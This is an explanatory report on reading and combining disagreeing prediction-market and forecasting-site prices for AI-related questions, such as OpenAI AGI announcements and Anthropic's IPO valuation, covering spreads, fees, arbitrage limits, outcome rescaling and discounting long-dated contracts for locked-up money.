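# Combining disagreeing prediction-market prices into one probability for an AI question

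## What venue prices are and how far they disagree

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. If a contract that pays 1 dollar when a bill passes sells for 30 cents, traders as a group put the chance of passage at about 30%. Several exchanges list questions about artificial intelligence, and so do play-money markets and forecasting websites where no money changes hands. In this report, "venue" means any of these.

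Venues often give different probabilities for what looks like the same question. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing in the following year that it had developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as smart as a person. Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, gave even odds that AGI would arrive before 2036. By spring 2026, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the crypto wallet Solflare's listing of the Kalshi contract, showed a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

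An analyst who wants to combine these prices into one probability has to work out which of them concern the same question, and then how to interpret the differences among those. Manifold's price of about 50% is for the arrival of AGI from any developer, while the Kalshi contract depends on an announcement by OpenAI. These are different questions, because OpenAI could announce a system that few outsiders would call AGI, or another company could develop AGI first.

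### From a price to a probability

A binary contract pays 1 dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. If the event has probability p, the contract pays p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p dollars on average, so its fair price in dollars equals the probability. Trading pulls the price toward that figure. If the contract for an OpenAI announcement trades at 12 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 20% expects to gain 8 cents on each contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% sells, and the price settles where the money on the two sides balances.

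A No share pays 1 dollar if the event does not happen. One Yes share and one No share together always pay 1 dollar, so their prices should add up to 1 dollar.

All of this assumes that trading is free, that money tied up in a contract could earn nothing elsewhere, and that traders care only about their average gain. No real venue meets those conditions, so a price is an approximate probability, and the error can differ between venues.

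### Three kinds of venue

Kalshi, Polymarket and PredictIt are real-money exchanges. Kalshi operates under the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Polymarket runs on a blockchain, and PredictIt is an older, smaller site devoted mostly to US politics. All three use an order book, a list of current offers to buy and sell, with their prices. In early November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a market on the AI company Anthropic's stock-exchange debut, offered Yes shares for a valuation of $1.50 to $1.75 trillion at 68.3 cents and No shares at 37.3 cents. Buying No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents, so the best prices for Yes were 68.3 cents to buy and 62.7 cents to sell. The page displayed 66%, their rounded midpoint.

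Manifold's users trade in mana, a play currency, mostly against an automated market maker, a formula that quotes a price at all times and shifts it after every trade. The simplest such formula keeps the number of Yes shares in a pool multiplied by the number of No shares constant. Suppose the pool holds 100 of each, which makes the price of Yes 50%, and a trader spends 10 mana on Yes. The market maker turns the 10 mana into 10 new shares of each kind, bringing the pool to 110 and 110, then gives the trader Yes shares until the product is back at 10,000. That leaves 90.9 Yes and 110 No in the pool, so the price of Yes rises to 110/200.9, or 54.8%. The smaller the pool, the further a given trade moves the price. On one Manifold question, *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, one user's 500-mana bet on No moved the price from 23% to 15%.

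Metaculus and Good Judgment Open have no trading. Users enter a probability, and the site combines the entries (Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight). After resolution, when the venue rules on whether the event happened, the site scores each forecaster. Forecasters mostly have their reputation at stake. Metaculus shows the number of forecasters beside each question, and the counts on its front page have ranged from 4 to 123.

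### Log-odds, calibration and the Brier score

Percentage points are a poor measure of gaps between prices near 0% or 100%. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 20% becomes −1.39. The four-point gap between 11% and 15% is 0.36 in log-odds, more than twice the 0.16 between 48% and 52%, and so reflects more than twice as much disagreement about the odds. The choice of scale matters for AI contracts because many of them trade at low prices.

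Prices are calibrated if events priced at p happen in a fraction p of cases, so about 15 of every 100 events priced at 15% should occur. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a test of calibration on about one million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Forecasts were highly calibrated overall, but breaking the data down further showed systematic over- and underestimation in some highly consequential areas.

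The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A 15% forecast scores 0.0225 if the event doesn't happen and 0.7225 if it does.

An analyst cannot choose between two disagreeing venues on calibration alone, because both may be well calibrated. Two venues might price the same 100 questions, ten of which end in Yes. One prices every question at 10%. The other prices 20 of them at 40%, of which eight happen, and the remaining 80 at 2.5%, of which two happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet they disagree on every question. The second has the better Brier score, 0.0675 against 0.09, because its prices separate the likely events from the unlikely ones.

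### How large the gaps are

The broadest measurement comes from Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*. They collected 102,275 events that ten real-money venues listed from 2018 to August 2025. The venues include Kalshi, Polymarket and PredictIt, and most of the others are small blockchain markets. They excluded sports, as well as Manifold and Metaculus, which they say have numbers that do not reflect real economic risk.

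Gebele and Matthes first had to identify contracts on the same question, since venues share no common identifier for events. They called two contracts equivalent if both would resolve the same way in every possible outcome, and one a subset of the other if its resolving Yes always implies that the other does too. For example, a win for J.D. Vance in 2028 implies a Republican win. Checking every pair would have taken on the order of 10 billion comparisons, so they kept only pairs from different venues, in the same subject category, with overlapping dates. This left about 10,000 candidates per contract. They then converted each contract's text into a numerical vector, kept its 20 nearest neighbours, and used a language model to classify how the remaining pairs were related, based on their resolution rules. As a check, one person labelled two samples of 1,000 pairs by hand, and the researchers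 estimated the rate of false matches at below 2%.

About 6% of events had a counterpart on another venue, counting subsets as well as exact equivalents. Matched events usually stay open for several weeks and attract more attention than the typical market, which lasts just over a day at the median. The number of matched pairs active in any six-week window rarely exceeded 100 until late 2022, but routinely exceeded 1,200 by 2025.

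They could reconstruct prices and trading costs for seven of the ten venues. They tested whether buying Yes on one venue and No on another cost less than the dollar the pair would pay. If Yes costs 40 cents on the first and No costs 55 cents on the second, the pair costs 95 cents and leaves 5 cents of profit. If fees and spreads (the difference between the best buying and selling prices on a venue) take 2 cents, a 3-cent deviation from parity remains. Among the 1,000 most heavily traded matches, prices were typically 2 to 4% away from parity after these costs, even where trading was most active. The gap between two displayed prices will usually be wider, because it also includes the costs.

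The price differences also last. Many pairs of equivalent contracts offered a profit after costs for nearly the whole time both were open, usually with the same venue priced higher throughout. In a second large group, there was almost never a profit because fees offset the difference. Gebele and Matthes assume a 6% fee on Futuur, a small venue, and at that level a five-point gap can persist without any profit to be made from it.

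The main example is the 2024 US presidential election, on which Polymarket traded $3.3 billion and Kalshi more than $1 billion. Before election night, the difference between their prices for a Trump win averaged about 3 cents after costs and reached 7 cents for sustained periods. Even these two contracts differed slightly, because Polymarket's resolved on media networks' calls and Kalshi's on the inauguration. A candidate could be called the winner but never take office, so the Polymarket contract would pay out in slightly more outcomes and could reasonably cost slightly more. Only a Kalshi price above Polymarket's would have offered a sure profit.

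Gebele and Matthes attribute the gaps to frictions. They argue that differing beliefs are not a plausible cause because everyone had access to the same news about the election. This conclusion goes further than their data. Frictions explain why a gap survives once it has opened, but not why traders on one venue set a higher price in the first place. People who read the same news can still disagree about it, especially when two venues draw on partly separate groups of traders. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket, lists regulation, named accounts, position limits and fees among the differences that can affect prices, but acknowledges that its data cannot separate their effects. The cause matters when combining prices, because a second price adds little if the gap comes only from frictions, whereas each price contains information the other lacks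 if the gap comes from differing beliefs.

The 2 to 4% figure is probably a low estimate for AI questions. Gebele and Matthes sorted events into twenty categories, including one for AI and computing, but they don't report a separate gap for that category, and most of their matches are political events. Their matching instructions were also lenient, because they told the language model to assume standard conventions where a contract left details open. That works for elections, but no standard convention settles what counts as AGI. Even on weather, the model and the human labeller both once wrongly matched two contracts on New York's highest temperature, although one used the weather station in Central Park and the other used the station at LaGuardia Airport.

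### Why arbitrage leaves the gaps open

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, for a profit that does not depend on the outcome. It works fairly well within a single venue. A trader who can buy a Yes share and a No share in the same Polymarket market for less than a dollar in total can immediately redeem the pair for a dollar. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, 2025) estimates that traders extracted about 40 million dollars from inconsistent prices within Polymarket.

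Traders cannot combine the pair across venues. Kalshi will not accept a Polymarket share as the other half of a position, so the trader must fund both sides in full and wait for both to resolve. For a contract about an AGI announcement by the end of 2029, the wait could last years, and a few cents of certain profit may be less than a savings account would pay. Gebele and Matthes show that in the election case, the same gaps implied annual returns from single digits to several hundred percent, depending on when the trader got the money back.

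Fees take a further share of the profit. Kalshi's published schedule charges 0.07 × C × p(1 − p) dollars on C contracts at price p, or $1.75 on 100 contracts at 50 cents and $0.63 on 100 at 10 cents. Many traders also cannot easily hold both halves of the position, because Kalshi mainly serves people in the United States and Polymarket directs American visitors to a separate US exchange. Even traders who hold both halves can lose on both if the two venues rule differently on a disputed event, and this risk is greater for vague AI contracts than for election contracts.

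Locked-up money cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Prediction Markets?*, a study of more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign, found that prices for identical contracts diverged across exchanges and that arbitrage opportunities peaked in the final two weeks, when most of these contracts would tie up money only briefly. Gebele and Matthes ran a simulation that, starting in 2022, always entered the most profitable pair of equivalent contracts and held it to resolution. It returned about 1,219% over 800 days after costs. If large sums could have earned that return, someone would presumably have invested them, so the opportunities were probably small, or riskier than the calculation allows for.

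Traders cannot arbitrage between Manifold or Metaculus and exchanges such as Kalshi, because Manifold bets are in mana rather than dollars and Metaculus forecasts cannot be bought or sold. Manifold and Metaculus probabilities move toward exchange prices only when users look at those prices and decide to follow them.

### What can lie behind a gap

The most common mistake in comparing AI contracts is treating contracts with different terms as the same question. Manifold's 2025 question would have resolved Yes if a top OpenAI executive claimed AGI, whereas the Kalshi contract requires OpenAI itself to announce it. DeFi Rate, a trade site, notes that in markets on the best AI model, Kalshi lists models while Polymarket lists companies. A company with two strong models would have two prices on Kalshi and one on Polymarket. DeFi Rate also notes that the December contracts depend on one leaderboard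 under particular settings.

If the questions match, one price may be stale because the last trade came before the latest news. Or the gap may be no wider than fees and spreads, so traders can't profit by closing it. Traders' money is also tied up until the contract resolves or they sell. This lockup pushes prices of distant events away from what traders believe, especially on a venue that pays no interest on deposits. A venue can also have its own bias, such as consistently pricing unlikely events too high.

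Any disagreement that remains after these checks is a difference in information or belief, because traders on one venue know something that the others do not or weigh the same facts differently. Averaging is meant for this kind of disagreement. When prices differ for any of the other reasons, averaging mixes a sound number with an error that the analyst could have removed.

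## Reading one comparable number from each venue

Polymarket's market on Anthropic's IPO valuation shows most of the problems of turning a venue's page into one usable probability. On 4 November 2026, fifteen days before the shares began trading, the market offered seven valuation ranges and an eighth outcome, no IPO by the end of 2027. Traders had exchanged about $319,000 across all eight, far less than the billions traded on the 2024 election.

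### Checking that the contracts describe the same event

Gebele and Matthes sort differences between resolution rules by whether they concern the source that decides the outcome, the cutoff time, or exceptions, such as how a venue handles disputes. An analyst should compare all of these, along with how each contract defines what it measures, before looking at any price.

In the Anthropic case, the definition mattered most. Duprey (2026) explains in *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%* that Polymarket multiplied the shares outstanding by the first day's closing price. At the $83 offer price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion on that count and about $1.5 trillion on the fully diluted count, which also includes shares that people have a right to receive later. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the stock closed at just over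 $97, which gives just under $1.3 trillion on the basic count and about $1.75 trillion on the diluted one. The first figure falls in the $1.25 to $1.50 trillion range, and the second is at the top edge of the next range up.

Duprey reports that the odds of a first-day close above $1.5 trillion fell from 89.6% to 27.95% in the month before the debut, and attributes the fall to the share count. Some traders may have been pricing the diluted valuation they saw in the news.

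Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* does not belong in a pool with the Polymarket price, although the two questions sound alike. The Manifold market tracks a futures contract on the company's market value after the IPO, and it stood at $1,739 billion on 18 November. That figure is a dollar amount and is not tied to the first-day close. To turn it into the probability of a range, an analyst would have to assume how widely the outcomes spread around it.

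Contracts that differ only in their deadline are still useful as bounds. The chance of an event by June can't exceed the chance of the same event by December, so a June price above the December price on another venue means at least one of them is wrong.

Venues also differ in what they do when the outcome is unclear. Metaculus can annul a question or resolve it as Ambiguous, and then it scores nobody. One of its examples is a question on when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", which the question had not clearly defined. A question on AGI could easily end the same way. A Metaculus forecast is therefore roughly the probability of Yes given that the question gets a clear answer, whereas the price of an exchange contract also depends on what the exchange pays if the outcome is unclear.

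### Last trade, midpoint or average

The best price for selling a share is called the bid, and the best price for buying one is the ask. For the $1.50 to $1.75 trillion range, the bid was 62.7 cents and the ask was 68.3, so the midpoint was 65.5 cents and the spread was 5.6. Polymarket's page showed 65.5% at the top, 68% (close to the ask) in the questions and answers below, and 62.8% (close to the bid) in a news summary. Someone copying a figure from the page could be 2.5 points above the midpoint or 2.7 points below it.

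The last trade price is the weakest of the possible quotes. It may be days old in a thin market, and even a fresh one depends on whether the last trader was buying or selling. In an example in Polymarket's *Prices and Order Books*, the midpoint is 8.5 cents and the last trade was at the 9-cent ask. If the next trader sells at the 8-cent bid, the last trade price drops by a cent even if nobody has changed their mind.

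The midpoint avoids this, but it is only as reliable as the two orders that define it. In the $2.00 to $2.25 trillion range, the displayed 7% was halfway between a bid of 3.2 cents and an ask of 11.1. The spread there was 1.33 in log-odds, compared with 0.25 for the leading range. Such a midpoint also takes very little money to move. Polymarket's example market accepts orders of five shares. At that minimum, a 10-cent bid would cost 50 cents and raise the midpoint from 7.15% to 10.55%. It helps to read further into the order book, calculate the average price of buying, say, $500 worth of shares and of selling the same amount, and take the midpoint of those two prices.

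Polymarket displays the last trade instead of the midpoint when the spread is wider than 10 cents. The $2.00 to $2.25 trillion range had a spread of 7.9 cents, close to that limit. A displayed percentage can therefore jump when one seller withdraws an order and the spread widens past 10 cents.

Spreads this wide are unusual. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, a study of Polymarket's order book, finds a median spread of about 4% for contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents and 13 to 18% for those under 10 cents. These must be percentages of the price, since a typical 5-cent contract could not have a 13-cent spread. Measured the same way, the spread was 8.5% for the leading Anthropic range and 110% for the $2.00 to $2.25 trillion range.

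A time-averaged price, such as the mean of the midpoints over the past day, makes a brief or manipulative order matter less. It fails when news arrives. Duprey reports that the $1.25 to $1.50 trillion range went from 39.85% to 61.95% in a single day. If it rose steadily, a 24-hour average would have stood near 51%, 11 points behind the market. And if nobody is posting new orders, the average merely repeats an old quote. (Averages that weight each trade by its size belong with the weighting of venues.)

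For most AI contracts, the midpoint between the bid and ask is the sensible default. An average over several hours is better when the spread is wide and there has been no news. If the spread exceeds about 10 points, the full range from bid to ask is more informative than any single number within it.

### Taking all quotes at the same moment

Comparing one venue's price from Wednesday with another's from Thursday would make the 22-point move that Duprey describes look like a large disagreement between venues. All quotes should come from within a few minutes of each other, with the time of each recorded.

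A venue's current price may predate recent news. Polymarket's order-book data include a timestamp and a code that changes whenever the book does, so if two readings have the same code, nobody added or removed an order between them. This is not a problem when there is no relevant news, but if a lab released a major model between the two readings, the quote is stale and the analyst should flag it or leave it out.

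### Fees and the range in which nobody trades

Fees don't usually shift the midpoint much, but they widen the range of beliefs consistent with a price. Polymarket's *Fees* gives the charge as C × r × p(1 − p) dollars for C shares at price p, the same form as Kalshi's. The rate r is 0.04 for technology and finance and zero for geopolitics, so an AI contract may carry no fee if Polymarket files it under geopolitics. Polymarket charges takers, who accept an existing order, but not makers, who post an order and wait. InGame, a trade site that compared fees in September 2026, lists a rate of 0.05 for Polymarket's separate US exchange and 0.07 for Kalshi, where makers pay a quarter of the taker fee.

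Other venues charge fees differently. According to InGame, Robinhood takes a flat 2 cents per contract, which is 40% of the price of a 5-cent contract. On ForecastEx, the Yes and No prices add up to $1.01 because the exchange builds its 1-cent fee into them, so an analyst should divide each price by 1.01 before reading it as a probability. According to Prediction Hunt, a company that blogs about prediction markets, PredictIt takes 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals. With the profit fee alone, a buyer at 60 cents needs to believe the chance is above 62.5% to expect a gain.

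For the leading Anthropic range, a taker who bought Yes paid 68.3 cents plus a fee of 0.04 × 0.683 × 0.317, or 0.87 cents. This was worthwhile only for someone who put the probability above 69.2%. A taker who bought No paid 37.3 cents plus a fee of 0.94 cents, which was worthwhile only for someone who put the probability of Yes below 61.8%. Anyone whose estimate was between 61.8% and 69.2% had no reason to accept either price.

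Suppose Kalshi had listed an identical contract with a bid of 60 cents and an ask of 62. Its midpoint would be 61%, 4.5 points below Polymarket's. A trader who tried to profit from the gap would buy Yes on Kalshi for 62 cents and No on Polymarket for 37.3, and pay 1.65 and 0.94 cents in fees. The pair would cost 101.9 cents and pay out 100.

The gap need not reflect any difference in belief. On Kalshi, takers would stay out if they believed the probability was between 58.3% and 63.6%. Someone who believed 63% would not trade at either venue's price, so the two prices could stay where they were even if everyone on both venues believed 63%.

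In general, a gap between midpoints is uninformative about beliefs when

gap ≤ h₁ + h₂ + f₁ + f₂,

where h is half the spread on each venue and f is the fee. Here the right-hand side is 2.8 + 1.0 + 0.94 + 1.65, or about 6.4 points, so a 4.5-point gap is well inside it. The test is somewhat generous, because a patient trader can post an order inside the spread and pay a lower fee or none. But that trader may wait a long time for someone to accept it, particularly in a thin AI market.

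### Outcomes that should add up to 100%

Exactly one of the eight Anthropic outcomes would happen, so their probabilities must sum to 100%. The prices did not.

| Outcome | Bid (cents) | Ask (cents) | Midpoint (%) | Rescaled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1.25T | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $1.25–1.50T | 5.1 | 7.8 | 6.45 | 6.4 |
| $1.50–1.75T | 62.7 | 68.3 | 65.5 | 64.9 |
| $1.75–2.00T | 15.0 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 17.8 |
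| $2.00–2.25T | 3.2 | 11.1 | 7.15 | 7.1 |
| $2.25–2.50T | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| $2.50T or more | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| No IPO by end of 2027 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Sum | 87.8 | 114.0 | 100.9 | 100 (before rounding) |

Buying every Yes share would have cost $1.14 for a certain payout of $1, and selling every one would have brought in only 88 cents. Neither trade makes money, so arbitrage doesn't force the midpoints to sum to exactly 100%. The simplest correction is to divide each midpoint by the total, which turns 65.5% into 65.5/1.009, or 64.9%.

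Dividing by the total takes most of the excess from the largest outcome, although the excess more likely comes from outcomes with wide spreads. Subtracting the 0.9 points in proportion to each outcome's spread instead leaves the leading range at 65.3%. The choice hardly matters when the total is this close to 100%. Rescaling the asks instead of the midpoints gives a much worse estimate of 68.3/1.14, or 59.9%, which is below the best bid.

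The outcomes must be exclusive and cover every possibility. Without a "no IPO" outcome, the other seven would describe the valuation given that an IPO happens, and the leading range would be 65.5/99.3, or 66.0%. Contracts on successive deadlines are not exclusive, because each deadline includes the earlier ones. The Kalshi prices for an OpenAI announcement of AGI (15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030) sum to 85%, but rescaling them would be an error.

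Metaculus does not make the numbers in a group of mutually exclusive outcomes sum to 100%, because it treats each outcome as a separate question and forecasters may skip some. Dividing each number by the total works there too, though a total far from 100% suggests that different people forecast different outcomes.

### What the Metaculus number is

The Community Prediction on Metaculus is a recency-weighted median. The site keeps only each person's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest, and weights them by rank, so newer forecasts count more. With n forecasters, it takes roughly √n new or updated forecasts to change the result substantially, or about 10 on a question with 100 people. The site leaves out bots by default. Older articles may instead quote the Metaculus Prediction, which used a statistical model to weight forecasters and has been deprecated since November 2024.

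The Metaculus prediction has no bid, ask or fee, but it can move without any news. In Metaculus's example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, for a median of 60%. When the second person withdraws, the prediction drops to 50%, even though the other two forecasts haven't changed.

By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. On a nine-year question, that is almost eleven months. Metaculus's probability for a long-running AI question can therefore reflect forecasts that predate several generations of models, so the number of recent updates is worth checking along with the total number of forecasters.

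### From a forecast date to a probability

Many AI questions on Metaculus are about when something will happen, whereas an exchange contract is about whether it will happen by a deadline. The cumulative curve, F(t), connects the two by giving the probability that the event happens by date t. Metaculus users can switch a question's graph to this curve and read the comparable probability at the contract's deadline.

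If only the quartiles are available, the analyst has to interpolate. On Metaculus (2024), 14 people forecast when an AI would be among the site's best forecasters. In a version from January 2025, the community put a 25% chance on the event happening by 3 February 2026, 50% by 7 July 2027 and 75% by 7 January 2029. Take a contract on the same event with a deadline of 31 December 2027. That date comes 177 days into the 550 days between the median and the upper quartile, so a straight line gives

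50% + 25% × 177/550 = 58.0%.

A straight line assumes that the event is equally likely on each day of the interval. If the daily risk is constant until the event happens, the chance that it has not yet happened falls from 50% to 25% along a curve, and the chance that it happens by the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5^(177/550), or 60.0%. The two-point difference between the methods is a reasonable estimate of the interpolation error. A median date of July 2027 is therefore compatible with a 40% chance that the event does not happen by the end of that year.

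Forecasts from before today need one more correction, because part of their probability may lie on dates that have already passed. If the event has not happened by today's date t, the probability for deadline D becomes

(F(D) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

If nobody had updated the example by 3 February 2026 and no AI had yet qualified, the 58% would become (58 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 44%. This adjusts only for the time that has passed. Progress in AI over the same months might justify a much higher number, but estimating it would require new forecasts.

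## Correcting long-dated prices for interest and locked-up money

Traders lose the interest they could have earned on money locked up in a contract. The loss is small over a few weeks, but on a contract about AGI before 2030 it can exceed the spread and fees combined, which makes the price a much less precise measure of what traders believe.

### The range of beliefs behind one price

Let r be the yearly return a trader could earn elsewhere, and T the number of years until the contract pays. A dollar paid in T years is worth d = (1 + r)^(−T) dollars today. If r is 4%, d is 0.962 for one year and 0.855 for four.

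Take a trader who cares only about the average gain and believes that the event has probability p. A Yes share pays p dollars on average, worth pd today, so the trader buys Yes only if its price q is at most pd. A No share costs 1 − q and is worth (1 − p)d today, so the trader buys No only if

q ≥ pd + 1 − d.

At any price between these two limits, the trader does better to leave the money in the bank. The same conditions, solved for p, give the beliefs that fit an observed price. If everyone shared the belief p, nobody would gain by trading at q as long as

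(q − (1 − d))/d ≤ p ≤ q/d.

For a 40-cent contract four years from resolution, the limits are (0.40 − 0.145)/0.855, or 29.8%, and 0.40/0.855, or 46.8%. The range is 17 points wide because 4% a year compounds to a 17% return over four years. The width always equals the total return the trader gives up, unless the range reaches 0% or 100%.

For a 3-cent contract one year out, the lower limit is negative, so the range runs from zero to 3.1%. Someone certain that the event won't happen could pay 97 cents for a No share and receive a dollar a year later, but that 3.1% gain is less than the 4% available elsewhere, so nobody has a financial reason to push the price down. At 4%, traders could believe the event has zero probability at any price below 3.8 cents with one year to run, or below 14.5 cents with four.

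| Price of Yes | Six months | One year | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 3.1–5.1% | 1.2–5.2% | 0–5.8% |
| 15 cents | 13.3–15.3% | 11.6–15.6% | 0.6–17.5% |
| 40 cents | 38.8–40.8% | 37.6–41.6% | 29.8–46.8% |
| 80 cents | 79.6–81.6% | 79.2–83.2% | 76.6–93.6% |

Dividing the Yes price by d gives only the upper end of the range for the probability. That figure is right if buyers of Yes set the price, but the price alone does not show whether they do. Dividing both prices by d turns a 40-cent Yes share into 46.8% and a 60-cent No share into 70.2%, which add up to 117%. Both cannot be right, because traders can redeem a pair of Yes and No shares for a dollar immediately, so the two cannot both sell at a discount.

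A later step that needs a single number can use the midpoint of the range, 0.5 + (q − 0.5)/d. This moves the 40-cent contract to 38.3%, a small shift compared with the 17-point range. The formula can give a negative number for cheap contracts with years to run, in which case only the range is usable.

Spreads and fees widen the range of beliefs that fit the quotes. If a Yes share costs y and a No share costs n, fees included, that range runs from 1 − n/d to y/d. With no wait, this gives the 61.8% to 69.2% found earlier for the leading range in Polymarket's Anthropic market. If that market had a year left to run, the same quotes would fit any belief from 60.2% to 71.9%.

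T is the time until traders can collect their money, which may differ from the time until the deadline. If a contract pays Yes holders as soon as the event happens, they wait less than No holders, who must wait the full term. Suppose Yes holders in the four-year example would wait two years on average. The upper limit then falls from 46.8% to 43.3%, while the lower limit stays at 29.8%. Traders can also sell before resolution, so someone who expects a model release to move the price within six months gives up only six months of interest. The range for a given r is therefore an outer limit.

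### Why prices move toward 50%

*Long-Term Prediction Markets* (Antweiler, 2012) argues that the cost of waiting reduces trading and also biases the price, because Yes and No buyers risk different amounts. At a price of 20 cents, a Yes buyer risks 20 cents and a No buyer risks 80. If the price is 2 cents too low, Yes buyers can expect a return of 10%. If it is 2 cents too high, No buyers can expect only 2.5%. On a one-year contract, with 4% available elsewhere, traders would correct the first error and ignore the second, so cheap contracts tend to stay too expensive. Above 50 cents the sides are reversed, and prices tend to stay too low.

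Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, reach the same conclusion by looking at which traders drop out. Suppose the price is 80 cents and traders could earn 10% elsewhere before the market resolves. Traders who put the probability between 78% and 88% stay out, and most of that range is above the price. If more traders put it just above 80% than just below, the market loses more buyers than sellers, and the price falls. That condition holds for many single-peaked distributions of belief, but not for every distribution.

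Page and Clemen tested this on Intrade, a real-money exchange that has since closed, using 512,612 transactions in 1,787 sports, political and other markets opened between 2002 and 2007. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. In political markets, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was larger for prices more than 100 days from expiry, as the theory predicts.

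Lost interest can explain only part of a bias this large. It would have to reach at least 9.3% (0.874/0.80 − 1) to explain why traders who believe an event is 87.4% likely would pay only 80 cents. Earning that much at 5% a year takes about 22 months, but the Intrade markets lasted 205 days on average. Intrade also paid interest on balances above $20,000, and the bias remained.

Page and Clemen suggest that the traders wanted a return far above a bank's interest rate. Someone who enjoys betting can't bet locked-up money again, and a skilled trader who makes 2% per trade could earn more than 10% by reusing the money in five trades. Buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those below earned 9.55% on the later half of the data, but a trader with a discount rate of 25% would have gained nothing from it. Calibration could also improve near the deadline because traders have more information.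 If an analyst recalibrates prices using slopes fitted by time to resolution, those slopes already include the effect of lockup, and a separate shift away from 50% would count it twice.

The model also fails for prices near 0 or 100 cents. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, nobody should pay more than about 95 cents for either side of a contract with a year to go, yet Intrade traders did. Page and Clemen suspect that some of them were gambling for its own sake or trying to influence the displayed price. Either motive would be a problem for AI contracts priced at a few cents, where few other traders have a reason to trade.

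### Measuring the discount from near-certain contracts

When a contract is almost certain to pay out, most of the gap between its price and a dollar must come from the wait for payment. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, used such contracts to measure the cost of lockup on Polymarket. They started with all 323,342 markets listed through the end of 2025 and selected those that were open for at least two weeks, had a usable price history, and had one side stay at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. They excluded markets that later reversed sharply.

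For each time to settlement, the point at which winners can collect, they took the highest prices in the sample. These should belong to the contracts with the least remaining doubt. Gebele and Matthes call the resulting line the near-certainty frontier and express it as a yearly return, the annualized settlement wedge. For a frontier price P with n days to settlement, the wedge is

(1/P)^(365/n) − 1.

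A price of 98 cents with 180 days left gives 4.2%.

The wedge was positive at every horizon. It was very high just before settlement, when a fraction of a cent earned over a few hours becomes a large yearly rate. It levelled off by about 20 days and rose again at longer horizons, with a hump at 230 to 260 days. It averaged 3.06% for the very highest prices, and 4.36% and 6.89% for two looser versions of the frontier that include slightly lower prices.

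These rates account for much of the apparent underpricing of distant, near-certain contracts. Before adjustment, the average payoff exceeded the price by about 6 cents more for each additional year to settlement. When Gebele and Matthes divided the prices by the estimated discount factor, this yearly increase fell by 48% with the strictest frontier, 60% with the middle one and 88% with the loosest. It fell by 56% to 93% when they estimated the frontier on one set of events and applied it to another.

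The lower figures are the safer estimates of the effect of lockup, because a looser frontier includes contracts with more doubt about the outcome, and the method counts that doubt as part of the discount. Excluding markets that later reversed creates a similar problem. Traders could not know in advance which markets would reverse, so part of the discount on the others may have been fair compensation for that risk.

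The adjustment also improved accuracy only slightly. For contracts more than 180 days from settlement, it reduced a measure of calibration error by 20% but the Brier score by only 0.6%, from 0.1070 to 0.1063. Only about 8% of the observations in that comparison were that far from settlement, so applying a rate of 3 to 7% to a four-year AI contract means extrapolating well beyond most of the data.

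Gebele and Matthes write the price as the probability multiplied by the discount factor d, but they estimate and test this on near-certain contracts, where the upper end of the range is plausible. Using the formula for a 40-cent AI contract would repeat the mistake of dividing the price by d.

Before the 2024 US election, the wedge moved somewhat with lending rates on Aave, a blockchain lending service, with a correlation of 0.30 at 90 days. That correlation weakened around the election, and the correlation with Treasury yields was weak throughout. Because neither rate tracks the wedge closely, a range of rates is a sensible choice for r on Polymarket. The result can be sensitive to the rate chosen. At 3.06%, the four-year contract at 40 cents fits beliefs from 32% to 45%, and at 6.89% it fits beliefs from 22% to 52%.

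A market's design can shrink the discount. On some Polymarket questions with several exclusive outcomes, traders can convert No shares on different outcomes into cash plus Yes shares on the rest. With five outcomes, a No share on each of four becomes 3 dollars in cash and one Yes share on the fifth. Only the Yes share has to wait for settlement, so a discount that would be 4 cents on an ordinary near-certain contract averages 1 cent per No share. Before correcting prices in an AI market with many outcomes, such as which company will have the best model, an analyst should check whether the market allows this conversion.

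Interest on positions should also bring near-certain prices closer to a dollar. Gebele and Matthes find that on Kalshi, which pays interest, the highest prices were closer to a dollar than Polymarket's at most horizons and varied less with time to settlement. The two sites also differ in their users, fees and rules, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of interest. Gebele and Matthes suggest that Polymarket's payments on selected markets could backfire, because a trader who holds both Yes and No in one of those markets earns the payment without betting on the outcome, and may then demand a higher return elsewhere on the site. They do not yet see clear signs of this in the data.

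### A near-impossible contract as a control

Polymarket listed a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. Gebele and Matthes report that No shares traded at about 96 cents for months. A buyer at that price would gain about 4.2% after waiting most of the year. Few observers would conclude from the price that traders saw a 4% chance of his return.

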